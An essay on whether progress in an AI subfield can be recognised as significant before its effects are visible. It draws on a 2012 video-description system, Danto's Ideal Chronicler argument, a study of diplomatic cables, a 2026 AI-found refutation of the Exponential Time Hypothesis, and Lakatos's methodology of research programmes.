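# Can progress in a subfield of AI be recognised as significant before its effects are visible?

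## A 2012 case and five meanings of "significant"

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is divided into many subfields, each with its own problems and tests, such as machine translation, video description or interpretability (the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs). A subfield progresses through individual results, and people usually have to judge these years before anyone can see what they led to. Reviewers choose which papers to accept, funders choose which projects to continue, and other researchers choose which ideas to take up. A new result often rests on a small dataset, covers a narrow domain and uses improvised techniques, so sceptics have reasons to expect that nothing will come of it. Some people conclude that we can only tell in hindsight which results mattered, while others hold that much of what makes a result matter is already present when it appears.

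People disagree partly because they use the word "significant" for several different properties of a result. A case from 2012 helps to separate these properties, because we now know what followed.

### The demonstration

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, reported on that year's conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a meeting for researchers who work with probability. He also began an informal survey of progress across AI subfields and declared the field's mathematical "neats" the winners over its improvising "scruffs". The most impressive demonstration he saw at the conference was "Video In Sentences Out", a program that took in short video clips and produced English sentences about them. Kevin Murphy, a Google researcher who had co-chaired the conference's programme, also named it as a favourite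 in *Google at UAI 2012* (2012).

In *Video In Sentences Out*, Barbu, Bridge and colleagues (2012) wanted to produce sentences that would tell a reader who did what to whom. The first stage of their system used object detectors, programs that draw a box around each thing in an image that looks like, say, a bicycle. They trained detectors for 25 classes of object. Training a model means automatically adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The examples here were objects that people had marked by hand in video frames, about 2,000 for a model of a person and about 1,000 for any other model. The researchers set the detectors to miss little, which meant accepting many false alarms. They still had to cap detections at twelve per frame, because each extra one used more compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

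A tracking algorithm then picked one detection from each frame so that the sequence of boxes followed the motion visible in the video. The output was a track, the path of one object through the clip. This step should also remove most false alarms, since a bicycle detected in only one frame does not make a smooth path.

The third stage matched tracks to verbs. For every frame, the system computed each track's position, speed, direction and acceleration, and for people a crude code for body posture, one of 49. It then scored the whole series with a hidden Markov model, which treats measurements as the visible trace of a process that passes through hidden states and assigns a likelihood to any new series. In *picked up*, for example, one participant first moves towards another that is at rest, and then the two move off together. The same verb applies whether the participants are a person and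 a cup or a cat and a ball. Barbu and colleagues trained two models for each of 48 verbs, one for events with a single participant and one for events with two, using between 16 and 200 clips for each model. When there were two participants, the system tried each as the doer and the other as the thing acted on, and kept the likelier assignment.

Last, the system filled in a sentence template that the researchers had written for the verb, such as "X approached Y". It took the noun from the detector's class and adjectives from the object's size and shape, adding colour only where the sentence would otherwise have been ambiguous. It chose between *quickly* and *slowly* using speed thresholds that the researchers had set for each verb. One result was "The upright person hit the big ball."

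The vocabulary had 118 words, including 48 verbs, 24 nouns, 20 adjectives and two adverbs. The clips were also restricted. They came from Mind's Eye, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, which had produced them specifically to test sentence descriptions. Barbu and colleagues trained on 3,480 clips and tested on 749 others, with an average length of about fifteen seconds. About 70 classes of object took part in the filmed events. The researchers kept the 25 that their detectors could find reliably, and these accounted for more than 90% of the participants.

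For each of the 749 test clips, the system produced three sentences, one for each of the three most likely verbs, giving 2,247 video-sentence pairs. Human judges decided whether each sentence was true of its clip and whether it was salient, meaning that it described an event that stood out. They judged 601 pairs true (26.7%) and 178 salient (7.9%). At least one sentence was true for 370 clips (49.4%), and at least one was salient for 138. The system's ranking did not help identify the true sentences. Its first choice was true 25.5% of the time and, by subtraction, its second and third choices were true 27.4% of the time.

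A newcomer would probably take these numbers for a failure. Hanson quoted them and called them "pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is". He added that there was a long way to go and progress was steady. His verdict depended on knowing how hard the problem was, which the percentages don't measure.

It also could not have rested on a comparison with a baseline, the earlier or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one, because Barbu and colleagues had none for their sentences. They knew of no previous system that gave such rich descriptions of video. They did not report how a simple method would have scored, such as filling templates with the most common nouns and verbs in the corpus, and a sentence like *The person walked* is presumably true of quite a few clips. Without such a figure, it is hard to know how much of the 26.7% was due to the detectors,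 tracks and Markov models. The researchers did run ablations, which remove one component of a system to see what it contributes, but only for verb recognition. There the posture codes improved accuracy, even though they made no sense to a human eye.

### What became of the method

Later researchers kept the task but dropped nearly all of the 2012 system's methods. *Video Description*, a survey of the subfield by Aafaq, Mian and colleagues (2018), places that system in a classical period of detectors and templates, which was followed by a short period of statistical methods borrowed from machine translation and then by neural networks. The survey attributes the change mostly to the amount of work the classical approach required. A classical system needs a detector for every kind of object and action, which is manageable for 25 classes but impractical for the range of videos people upload to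 YouTube. Hand-written templates have the same problem, because there are too many kinds of event and too many ways of describing them.

The replacement arrived within about two years. Venugopalan, Rohrbach and colleagues (2014), in *Translating Videos to Natural Language Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, built the first system for video that ran from pixels to sentence as a single trained neural network, that is, a large mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. One part of it was a minor variant of AlexNet, a network for classifying still images, and came already trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures. It turned every tenth frame of a clip into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the system averaged those lists into one. A second part, a recurrent network, then put out the sentence a word at a time. Training adjusted this part to make the human descriptions as probable as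 possible, where the log-probability of a sentence S given a video V is a sum over its words:

log p(S | V) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | V, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each word thus depended on the video and the words before it. The system needed no list of objects chosen in advance, and it used no tracks, explicit roles or templates.

The clips were a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which researchers score and compare systems. It had 1,970 YouTube snippets, each with around 40 English descriptions, and 1,200 of the snippets were for training. Video benchmarks have since become much harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, describes one called Video-MME, which has questions about videos up to an hour long and separate accuracy scores for short, medium and long videos.

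Because they had a benchmark, Venugopalan and colleagues could use a proper baseline, the best existing template system for the same clips, which was more recent than that of Barbu and colleagues. On BLEU, a score that counts how many word sequences a sentence shares with human descriptions, the network got 33.3 and the template system 13.7. Human judges who ranked sentences for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5 gave the network 2.93 and the templates 2.26. Sentences written by people got 4.65. The network clearly won on both measures, but the judges gave the templates better marks for grammar, 3.99 against 3.46, which is unsurprising because a person had half written the templates' sentences. Also, when the network learned from the video clips alone, it named the subject, verb and object of a clip slightly less accurately than the template system. It overtook the templates on verbs and objects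 only after extra training on tens of thousands of captioned photographs.

Averaging over frames also discarded their order, so a clip and the same clip played backwards gave the network practically the same input. Nothing in that input distinguished picking up a cup from putting it down. The hidden Markov models of 2012 were meant to capture such sequences, though they often got them wrong.

Specialised video networks have since been partly replaced in turn by general-purpose models. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reported that a general-purpose model rivalled specially tuned systems on a benchmark of dense captioning, which requires a separate description of each event in a video. Google's current developer documentation presents describing video as one of many abilities of its Gemini models, and says that such uses "would have historically required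 domain specific models".

The task has also become more demanding. According to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), an early dataset from 2016 paired each clip with one short sentence, mostly about the subject and its immediate action. The aim is now long, structured descriptions, and captions of about 100 words from untrained crowdworkers are considered too short and generally unreliable.

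Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had six current models describe 196 clips with a median length of ten seconds. The models wrote a paragraph on each clip, typically of 64 to 95 words, and trained annotators either accepted it as it stood or corrected it. On the clips for which every model had a verdict, the share accepted ranged from 54.1% to 72.7% across the models. One model mistook a person's two hands for two people and described them working together. Others described a movement of the camera as a movement of the objects in front of it. These rates are not directly comparable with the 26.7% of 2012, because a single wrong detail could prevent an eighty-word paragraph from being accepted, while the earlier judges only had to agree that one short sentence from a 118-word vocabulary was true. The improvement is almost certainly much larger than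 the percentages suggest. BLEU would not reveal it, since Khedia and colleagues found that it separated accepted from rejected paragraphs no better than chance.

Traces of the older approach survived. *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (2021) credits early template work with lessons that helped later researchers. It also describes a partial return to that approach. Researchers set aside the explicit identification of actors and objects once neural networks could recognise images well, but more recent work found it valuable again. Barbu continued to connect sentences to video. In a later talk, *From Language to Vision and Back Again*, he described a function that scores how well a sentence fits a clip, from 0 to 1. The same function can be used for search by scoring one sentence against many videos.

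### Five meanings

Was the 2012 result significant, then? The answer depends on which of the following properties one has in mind.

| Meaning | Definition | When it becomes a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | An improvement that survives a fair comparison with well-tuned earlier methods | At the time |
| Explanatory value | What the result teaches about why a method works or a problem is hard | At the time, though it may take longer to find out whether the lesson is true |
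| Reach | The range of tasks, data and model sizes over which the gain holds | At the time, though many of the tests come later |
| Enabling role | The extent to which later advances depended on the result | Later |
| Uptake | Use, citation or adoption of the result by others | Later |

A real gain can exist without anyone knowing it at the time. Whether one system would do better than another on the same clips, with the same judges, doesn't depend on anybody running the comparison. Nobody ran it for the 2012 sentences. Barbu and colleagues had a new kind of output and a real gain on a component, since posture information improved the recognition of verbs. The 2014 comparison shows that the measure also matters, because the same network was ahead on relevance and behind on grammar.

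David Chapman, a former AI researcher, finds much of the field lacking in explanatory value. In the Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* he complains that papers commonly report only that some architecture got some percentage correct on some task. A higher percentage may be useful, but Chapman doesn't consider it scientific progress until somebody understands where the improvement came from. The 2012 paper does fairly well by this standard. Barbu and colleagues pointed out that popular methods of recognising events often succeeded through accidents of the data, for instance by identifying diving from the blue of the pool, and that such methods could not determine who was acting on whom. Any reader in 2012 could see both points without knowing what happened afterwards.

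The same paper makes a bolder claim that has held up less well. According to its abstract, extracting the information for such sentences "requires" recovering object tracks, the assignment of tracks to roles, and changing posture. Venugopalan and colleagues recovered none of these explicitly and got more relevant sentences than a template system did. This doesn't quite refute the claim, because their network did not use the order of events, and a sentence can be relevant to a clip while getting wrong who did what. Still, "requires" was arguably too strong for producing a useful description.

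Reach was unusually easy to judge from the design. Each new noun would have required a new detector and about a thousand hand-marked examples, and each new verb two more Markov models, a template and a set of speed thresholds. Anyone could have worked out in 2012 how much work ten thousand nouns would take. In other cases reach is harder to discover, because the datasets or computers for a proper test do not exist yet. Even then, reach is a property of the method, because it depends on what would happen if someone tried the method on other material, and later developments only make it possible to try.

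A result's enabling role depends partly on later history, so the 2012 system could not have had one until later advances built on it. As far as the record shows, the major later advance, by Venugopalan and colleagues, did not depend on it much. They drew on image classification, image captioning and machine translation. They cite the 2012 paper in their opening paragraph as an example of a solution for a narrow domain, and their network would probably have looked much the same without Barbu and colleagues' work. The result with the large enabling role was AlexNet, which won an image-classification contest in 2012 and had nothing to do with video, so anyone looking only at demonstrations of video description would have missed it.

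The citation in that opening paragraph is uptake, and so is the system's place in the survey by Aafaq and colleagues. So a system can have uptake while playing little enabling role. Uptake is also the easiest property to count, which gives it a prominence it may not deserve.

Official definitions tend to combine several of these meanings. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, instructs its reviewers to consider under "Significance" whether a paper handles a difficult task better than previous work, whether it demonstrably advances understanding, and whether others are likely to use its ideas or build on them. Reviewers can check the first two against the paper itself, but the third requires a forecast. NeurIPS also has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for papers whose ideas are too large to validate in one publication, and reviewers have to judge the significance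 of these papers mostly by that forecast.

Because the meanings are separate, a result can be a good guide to whether a task will be solved but a poor guide to the method. Somebody could have correctly inferred from the demonstration that computers would fairly soon describe ordinary video in words, and wrongly inferred from the same evidence that they would do it with more detectors, Markov models and templates. Hanson's remark about steady progress concerns only the task. Murphy came closer to predicting methods when he wrote that the conference's techniques would grow in importance as organisations combined structured prior knowledge with raw data. He was writing about the conference as a whole and may have been right about much of it, but video description mostly moved away from those techniques in the years that followed.

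### Real and estimated progress

Philosophers of science disagree about what progress is, and their dispute affects how to read the case. Ilkka Niiniluoto surveys it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). On the traditional view, science progresses by accumulating knowledge, adding new established truths to old ones. Karl Popper thought theories are overthrown too often for that, and proposed that successive theories may come closer to the truth even if each is false. Thomas Kuhn judged progress by the capacity to solve problems, without reference to an ultimate truth.

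These accounts of progress lead to different judgements about video description. If progress is problem-solving, the 2014 network was a large step because its sentences fitted the clips better, and it hardly matters that nobody could explain them. If progress is the growth of knowledge, the point about the blue pool may matter more than either system's score. On Popper's view, the paper's overstated claim about tracks and roles could count as progress, provided it was nearer the truth than the assumption that surface patterns in the image were enough.

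None of the three accounts was made for AI, which is only partly a science. Chapman lists six fields from which AI borrows its standards: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. A live demonstration that delights a conference audience succeeds as spectacle whether or not it meets the other standards, so it is reasonable to discount Hanson's and Murphy's enthusiasm a little.

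The most useful idea for this question is Niiniluoto's distinction between real and estimated progress, which applies to all of these accounts. A step from A to B can be real progress without anyone knowing it. It is estimated progress if it seems to be progress on the available evidence, and people can always tell whether they are in a position to claim that. The two would coincide if there were a mechanical test for having come nearer to the goal, but in research there usually isn't.

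Niiniluoto illustrates the gap with a journey. A traveller who only wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki can measure success by the distance from home, but one who wants to reach San Francisco has to know the distance that remains. The two measures determine each other only if there is a single road. Real progress, he suggests, depends on the distance to the destination, but researchers do not know where the destination is, so they have to estimate that distance from how far they have come. The figure of 26.7% is like the distance from home. The audience could learn from it that a machine could now do some of what no machine had done before, but not whether detectors and templates could achieve the rest.

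The philosopher Larry Laudan argued from difficulties like these that a goal is rational only if people can recognise when they have attained it, and so ruled out truth as a goal of science. Niiniluoto replies that this requirement is too strong, and that a goal is acceptable if there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it. A reasonable indicator can still mislead in a particular case, as the 2012 score would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to favour templates.

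## The argument that significance depends on the future

In his reply to Laudan, Niiniluoto assumes that people can find reasonable indicators of progress while the work is still going on. In the 1960s, the American philosopher Arthur Danto made an argument that seems to rule this out for a large class of judgements. He was writing about wars and revolutions, but the argument applies easily to research, and Imre Lakatos later came to a similar view about whole lines of scientific work. If Danto was right, nobody at the 2012 conference could have known what the video demonstration would mean for its subfield, however well they understood it.

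### The Ideal Chronicler

Danto imagined a perfect witness to the present, whom he called the Ideal Chronicler. In the passage that the blog post *Fixity of the Past* (2023) quotes, this witness learns of every event as it occurs, including other people's private thoughts. The Chronicler writes everything down at once and makes no mistakes, but has no knowledge of the future. The argument then goes as follows:

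1. The Ideal Chronicler knows everything that has happened up to the present moment.
2. To say what an event's significance was, historians use narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one.
3. Nobody can know that a narrative sentence is true until the later event has happened.
4. So the Chronicler cannot write narrative sentences about the present, and cannot state the significance of what is happening.
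5. Everyone else alive at the time knows less than the Chronicler, so they cannot state it either.

Danto's stock example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". *Danto's Dialectic* quotes his definition of such sentences, which "refer to at least two time-separated events" while describing only the earliest. This one describes an event in 1618, when rebels in Prague threw royal officials out of a window, but it is true only because the fighting went on until 1648. A Chronicler in 1618 with a perfect record of the event and everyone's intentions still could not have written the sentence.

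Equivalent sentences about AI are easy to write. "The image classifier that video-description systems would soon build on won a contest in 2012" is a narrative sentence about AlexNet. A Chronicler that year could have recorded the network's score, its code and its makers' hopes for it, but not that Venugopalan and colleagues would use a variant of it in a video system two years later.

The argument is valid, but it proves less than people tend to take from it. It concerns what someone can know, so it does not rule out forecasts. An observer in Prague could have thought, with good reason, that a long war was likely. The argument also assumes that an event's significance always lies in its connection to later events, which is plausible for the start of a war but much less so for a measured improvement over an earlier method.

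### Unsettled facts and missing concepts

Northcott, in *What did Danto show?*, accepts that the Chronicler falls short and finds two separate causes, either of which would be enough by itself.

The first is that the later facts are not yet settled. Suppose a population of animals splits in two. The split was a speciation event if the smaller group eventually becomes a new species, which takes many generations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Northcott quotes, pointed out that biologists can therefore identify such an event only in retrospect. Studying the animals more closely on the day of the split would not help, because the fact that makes it a speciation event doesn't exist yet.

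The second cause is that nobody has the concept needed to describe the event. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours looking for fossils in the rocks of Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Both men missed the marks of a vanished glacier all around them, including scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines. Darwin wrote years later that a burnt-down house could not have told its story more plainly than the valley did. The facts had been settled for thousands of years, but the two men lacked the idea of a glacial valley. Northcott gives the further example of old astronomical photographs, some of which turned out to include images of black holes, though they were taken before anyone knew what a black hole was.

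According to Northcott, the Thirty Years War involves both causes. They are still worth distinguishing because they leave people with different options. When the facts are unsettled, people can only wait for them to be settled or try to influence them. When a concept is missing, somebody may think of it tomorrow, and the evidence may already have been recorded.

Northcott thinks little of practical importance follows from this. People who cannot explain an event can normally improve their chances by finding out more about the present. In Danto's cases the expected gain from doing so is zero, which Northcott regards as the argument's one real consequence for knowledge. But people already knew that an explanation has to wait if the facts are unsettled, and they should have known that later concepts may overturn current explanations. Neither is a reason to stop investigating, especially since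 most new concepts come from investigation.

The argument that significance depends on the future is persuasive for historians, who mostly want to explain things. Northcott explicitly sets prediction aside because it isn't usually their goal. But a funder choosing between two projects does need to predict. More scrutiny of a new method can improve a poor forecast of its later influence, though it cannot turn a belief about that influence into knowledge. How much it improves the forecast is an empirical question.

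### Properties and relations

In *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, Virmajoki (2025) makes the more basic objection that the thought experiment rests on a confusion between the properties of events and the relations between them. He concludes that it establishes only trivial points about historical truth being retrospective.

A preprint that defends him, *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge*, uses the example of a father. When a man's child is born, it becomes true that he is the child's father, but fatherhood is a relation between two people, and his intrinsic nature does not change. In the same way, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" expresses a relation between the events of that year and the decades that followed, and the events of 1618 gained no new feature in 1648. *Fixity of the Past* adds that the Chronicler, by definition, may not record relations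 across time. If so, it is unsurprising that a historian who may record them has truths that the Chronicler lacks.

The objection works best against people who go further than Danto did. *Nonfixity of past* (First Things) describes one such view. The philosopher David Weberman holds that events themselves change as time passes, not only our descriptions of them, although a "skeletal past" stays fixed. Danto allowed that past events acquire new properties, but only because they come to stand in new relations to later ones, and he denied that anything acts on the past events.

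Paul Roth, a philosopher of history who defends Danto, has replied with an argument from substitution. Philadelphia was founded in 1682, and Philadelphia is the city that served as the first capital of the United States, so the city that served as the first capital was founded in 1682. This is a truth about 1682 in words that nobody could have used at the time. The preprint accepts every step but answers that swapping one name for another doesn't turn a relation into a property. That seems right, but the two sides differ little, since both agree that the sentence is true and that people in 1682 could not have known it.

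Virmajoki's objection resolves a puzzle about the past, but it does not give people judging a new result the knowledge they lack. They cannot examine the relation between that result and later events, because those events have not happened yet.

The objection does help show which meanings of "significant" Danto's argument applies to. A real gain is also a relation between a new system and an earlier one, but both systems exist when the result appears. Nobody compared the 2012 sentences with those of a simple method, so a perfect chronicle of that year would have no entry for the comparison. Anyone with the clips and a few judges could have made it within weeks. The same is true of reach wherever the other tasks and datasets already exist. Both have to be tested by experiment, however long people wait.

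Explanatory value falls only partly within Danto's argument. Before a result has had any consequences, it can help explain why a problem is hard, as the 2012 paper did by pointing out that diving can be recognised from the blue of the pool. But people can miss a lesson because they lack the concept for it, as happened with the moraines in Cwm Idwal. Only the enabling role and uptake fall entirely within the argument, because they consist of relations to work that other people have not done yet. For those two, the remaining question is how badly people forecast them in practice.

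### The diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent and received between 1973 and 1979. Most were routine, such as the travel schedules of officials. Decades later, government historians compiled the official record of US foreign policy for those years and included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%. The researchers treated each cable as a stand-in for an event, and the historians' selection as the measure of whether that event proved significant.

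The team had no direct ratings from the diplomats, so two of its historians read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 pieces of accompanying information that seemed to show how important the sender considered the contents at the time. One was the tag "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Secrecy raised a cable's score, and a label for administrative business lowered it.

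To approximate the Ideal Chronicler, Risi and colleagues also trained a model on much more information, including the text of the cables, which they summarised as a mixture of 500 topics. The model learned from the cables of 1973 to 1978 which kinds historians later selected, and then had to pick out the selected cables of 1979. It therefore had a record of historians' earlier choices, which Danto's Chronicler had no particular use for.

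Two measures describe the outcome. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly important, and recall is the share of truly important items that get flagged. For 1979, when historians chose 168 cables out of 321,654, the counts were these:

| | Contemporaries' scores | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
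| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |

The contemporaries' scores produced about 44 false positives for every cable they correctly identified, compared with about six for the model. Both missed more than four-fifths of the cables that historians later wanted.

It would be wrong to conclude from the 2.2% that contemporaries had no idea what mattered. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the whole collection concerned events as prominent as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. The low precision comes mostly from the base rate, which is the share of all items of a kind that turn out to matter. In 1979 that was about one cable in 1,900. If t is the share of important items that a judge flags, f the share of unimportant items that the judge flags by mistake, and r the number of unimportant items for each important one, then

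precision = t / (t + r × f)

At the threshold used for the table, the contemporaries' scores flagged 10.1% of the chosen cables and only 0.23% of the others, so a chosen cable was about 43 times as likely to be flagged. If there were equal numbers of both kinds (r = 1), precision would be 98%. In the actual archive r was about 1,914, and the same scores and threshold gave a precision of 2%.

Risi and colleagues show the effect with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

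F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each mixture of chosen and unchosen cables, they set the threshold that gave the best F1. Over all seven years, the contemporaries' scores reached an F1 of 0.86 with one unchosen cable for each chosen one. That fell to 0.33 with fifty, 0.24 with a hundred, and 0.05 in the full collection. Flagging every cable would get 0.67 in the balanced sample and less than 0.002 in the full collection, so the 0.86 is less impressive than it looks and the 0.05 is somewhat better. On the full set for 1979, the model got 0.14.

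These figures for diplomatic cables cannot simply be applied to AI papers, where the base rate depends on how strictly "important" is defined. But the same arithmetic applies whenever important results are rare. If one result in a thousand in a subfield will have a large enabling role, even a reviewer with good judgement should expect most of the results they favour to have little effect. To be right half the time while catching half of the important results, the reviewer would have to wrongly favour no more than about one unimportant result in 2,000.

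The contemporaries' most confident mistakes were nearly all secret cables, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Diplomats had marked these as delicate, not as historically important, and the text was enough for the model to reject both. The model made a different kind of mistake. It gave almost its lowest score to a brief cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians chose the cable because they could see it as a moment in the history of gay rights. It was the only chosen cable on the subject, it carried an administrative label, and the word "homosexuality" had little weight in any of the 500 topics. This case resembles Cwm Idwal more than the split population, because the cable's contents were clear in the 1970s but the people who decided what counted as foreign-policy history did not yet care about them.

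The historians' selection is an imperfect standard. The sociologist Emily Erikson, commenting in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), noted that it rested on the subjective judgement of a few people. Those people probably did not look at all two million cables. They also had no reason to print ten cables about one negotiation when two would do, so a judge who correctly saw that the negotiation mattered and flagged all ten would be marked wrong on eight. Risi and colleagues checked the model's 173 false positives by hand and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices. Counting those as correct would raise its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24, which is much better but still low. Nobody knows how closely a second group of historians would have agreed with the first, so one can't tell how much of the error comes from the forecasts and how much from the historians'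 selection.

The researchers judged that Danto was "substantively correct", and compared the result with other outcomes that people predict badly, such as the scientific impact of papers. The result may support Danto's argument less than this suggests. His argument was about knowledge, and would still hold if the model had found every cable. The study measures how well a forecaster can do with good information but without knowing the future. Such forecasts seem to be well above chance but far from certain. The model's precision was 13.5%, against 2.2% for the contemporaries' scores, and this advantage came entirely from material that was available before historians made their selection for 1979.

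How useful the forecast is depends on its purpose. According to Scientific American, a version of the model tuned for recall could discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of those that historians chose. In an archive the size of 1979's, that would leave about 13,000 cables to read, including roughly one in a hundred that historians chose. This would be a very poor list of historic documents, but it would save an archivist a great deal of time.

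### A hard case: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The difficulty seems not to apply to some results. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and specialists recognised the refutation's importance within days. The result is in theoretical computer science, not a subfield of AI, but it is a good test of whether we always have to wait to judge a result's significance.

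The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Each condition is satisfied if at least one of three named variables has a specified value. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential time is unavoidable, meaning that there is some constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm needs time at least 2^(cn). A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions with more variables. Under SETH, as the conditions get longer, the best possible improvement over trying every setting shrinks towards nothing.

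OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of about

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, so for any c one cares to name, the exponent eventually falls below cn. That is enough to refute ETH, and SETH falls with it. Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, but that also refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result.

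Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was "toast". He could also say which results depended on it. Researchers had used ETH to show, for instance, that the obvious method of finding k mutually connected points in a network is close to the best possible. They had used its stronger form, SETH, to show that certain problems about comparing long lists of vectors need roughly quadratic time. All such results lost their support at once. By Anthropic's count, reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger.

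Danto's argument covers relations between an event and later events, but the refutation's first effect was on papers from the previous 27 years. Nobody needed hindsight to see that effect, because those papers already existed and even stated the condition under which they would lose their support. For example, the title of a well-known paper in Anthropic's reference list says that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another, cannot be computed in much less than quadratic time "(unless SETH is false)".

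The question's importance was also on record. In a 2016 post on the same blog, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow listed SETH among the assumptions that the field relied on to show that problems are hard. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in these assumptions, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. People can agree that a conjecture is important even when they have rather little evidence that it is true. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published a draft he had written about two years earlier on why the field believed various hardness conjectures. For a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, he could say only that many people had failed to find a much faster algorithm and that he thought none existed.

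Specialists found the limits of the result just as quickly. Fortnow pointed out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem and several others, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. One day after the announcement, Szeider worked out that the algorithm tries all the possibilities, and so saves no work, on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could hold an input of that size. This fits the formula, in which the fraction in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. People therefore knew before the end of October that the algorithm was a real theoretical gain with no practical benefit.

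Danto's argument still applies to the enabling role. Fortnow stressed that the results which lost their support may still be true. The refutation will have opened up a large area if faster algorithms follow for the problems they concern, but it will have mattered much less if other researchers prove the same limits another way. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by the time Fortnow wrote, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the algorithm also gives ordinary machines a faster way to simulate a class of idealised guessing machines. These early signs don't show what the method will have led to in ten years.

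Few results in AI arrive under such favourable conditions. The 2012 video system had no well-known conjecture to refute, and no body of earlier papers depended on whether it worked. When a field has agreed on its questions beforehand, people can recognise significant results with much less forecasting, even when many arrive at once. On the evening of 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By the next day, Fortnow had picked out a handful in *Open No More* (2026), including a proof of the unique games conjecture, another of the assumptions on his 2016 list. He added that the rest would take a while to process. A method in one of the less famous manuscripts may prove more useful than any of the theorems he named, but he could not have identified it from a list of open problems.

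## Judging a research programme while it is under way

Most AI results belong to a line of work in which each system repairs some fault of the one before, and people have to decide whether the line as a whole is making progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called such lines research programmes. He thought they were the right thing to judge, and he proposed a standard for telling good ones from bad ones. The standard uses a programme's public record, so in principle anyone can apply it at any time, but Lakatos admitted that the record can later improve or worsen.

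### Hard cores and novel predictions

Researchers in a programme treat a few central claims, its hard core, as settled for the time being. The core alone often predicts nothing. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not tell anyone what will appear in the night sky until an astronomer adds assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they are moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out what happens when a prediction fails:

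1. If the core and the added assumptions are all true, astronomers will observe O.
2. They do not observe O.
3. So the core and the added assumptions are not all true.

When a test goes badly, logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to give up. Researchers in a programme keep its core assumptions and change others. Lakatos called the assumptions they are willing to change the protective belt, because changing them protects the core.

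In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation, proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first, and calculates where the unseen planet must be. If no telescope can find it, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite records no cloud, the Newtonian can suggest that its instruments rest on a mistaken theory.

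Each of these moves could be an excuse, but Lakatos counted the series as an outstanding success, provided some of the predictions came true, because each move added a new prediction that people could test. By his standard, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that its predecessor and its rivals did not, and at least some of these predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing.

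Lakatos's favourite example of success was Halley's comet, which he described in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973). Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and observations of a short stretch of the comet's path to calculate that it would return in 72 years. It did, after both Newton and Halley had died.

A prediction can also concern a fact that is already known. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a slight shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Under the original definition, the shift was not a novel fact, so it did not count in favour of Einstein's programme. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's core was not devised to explain it.

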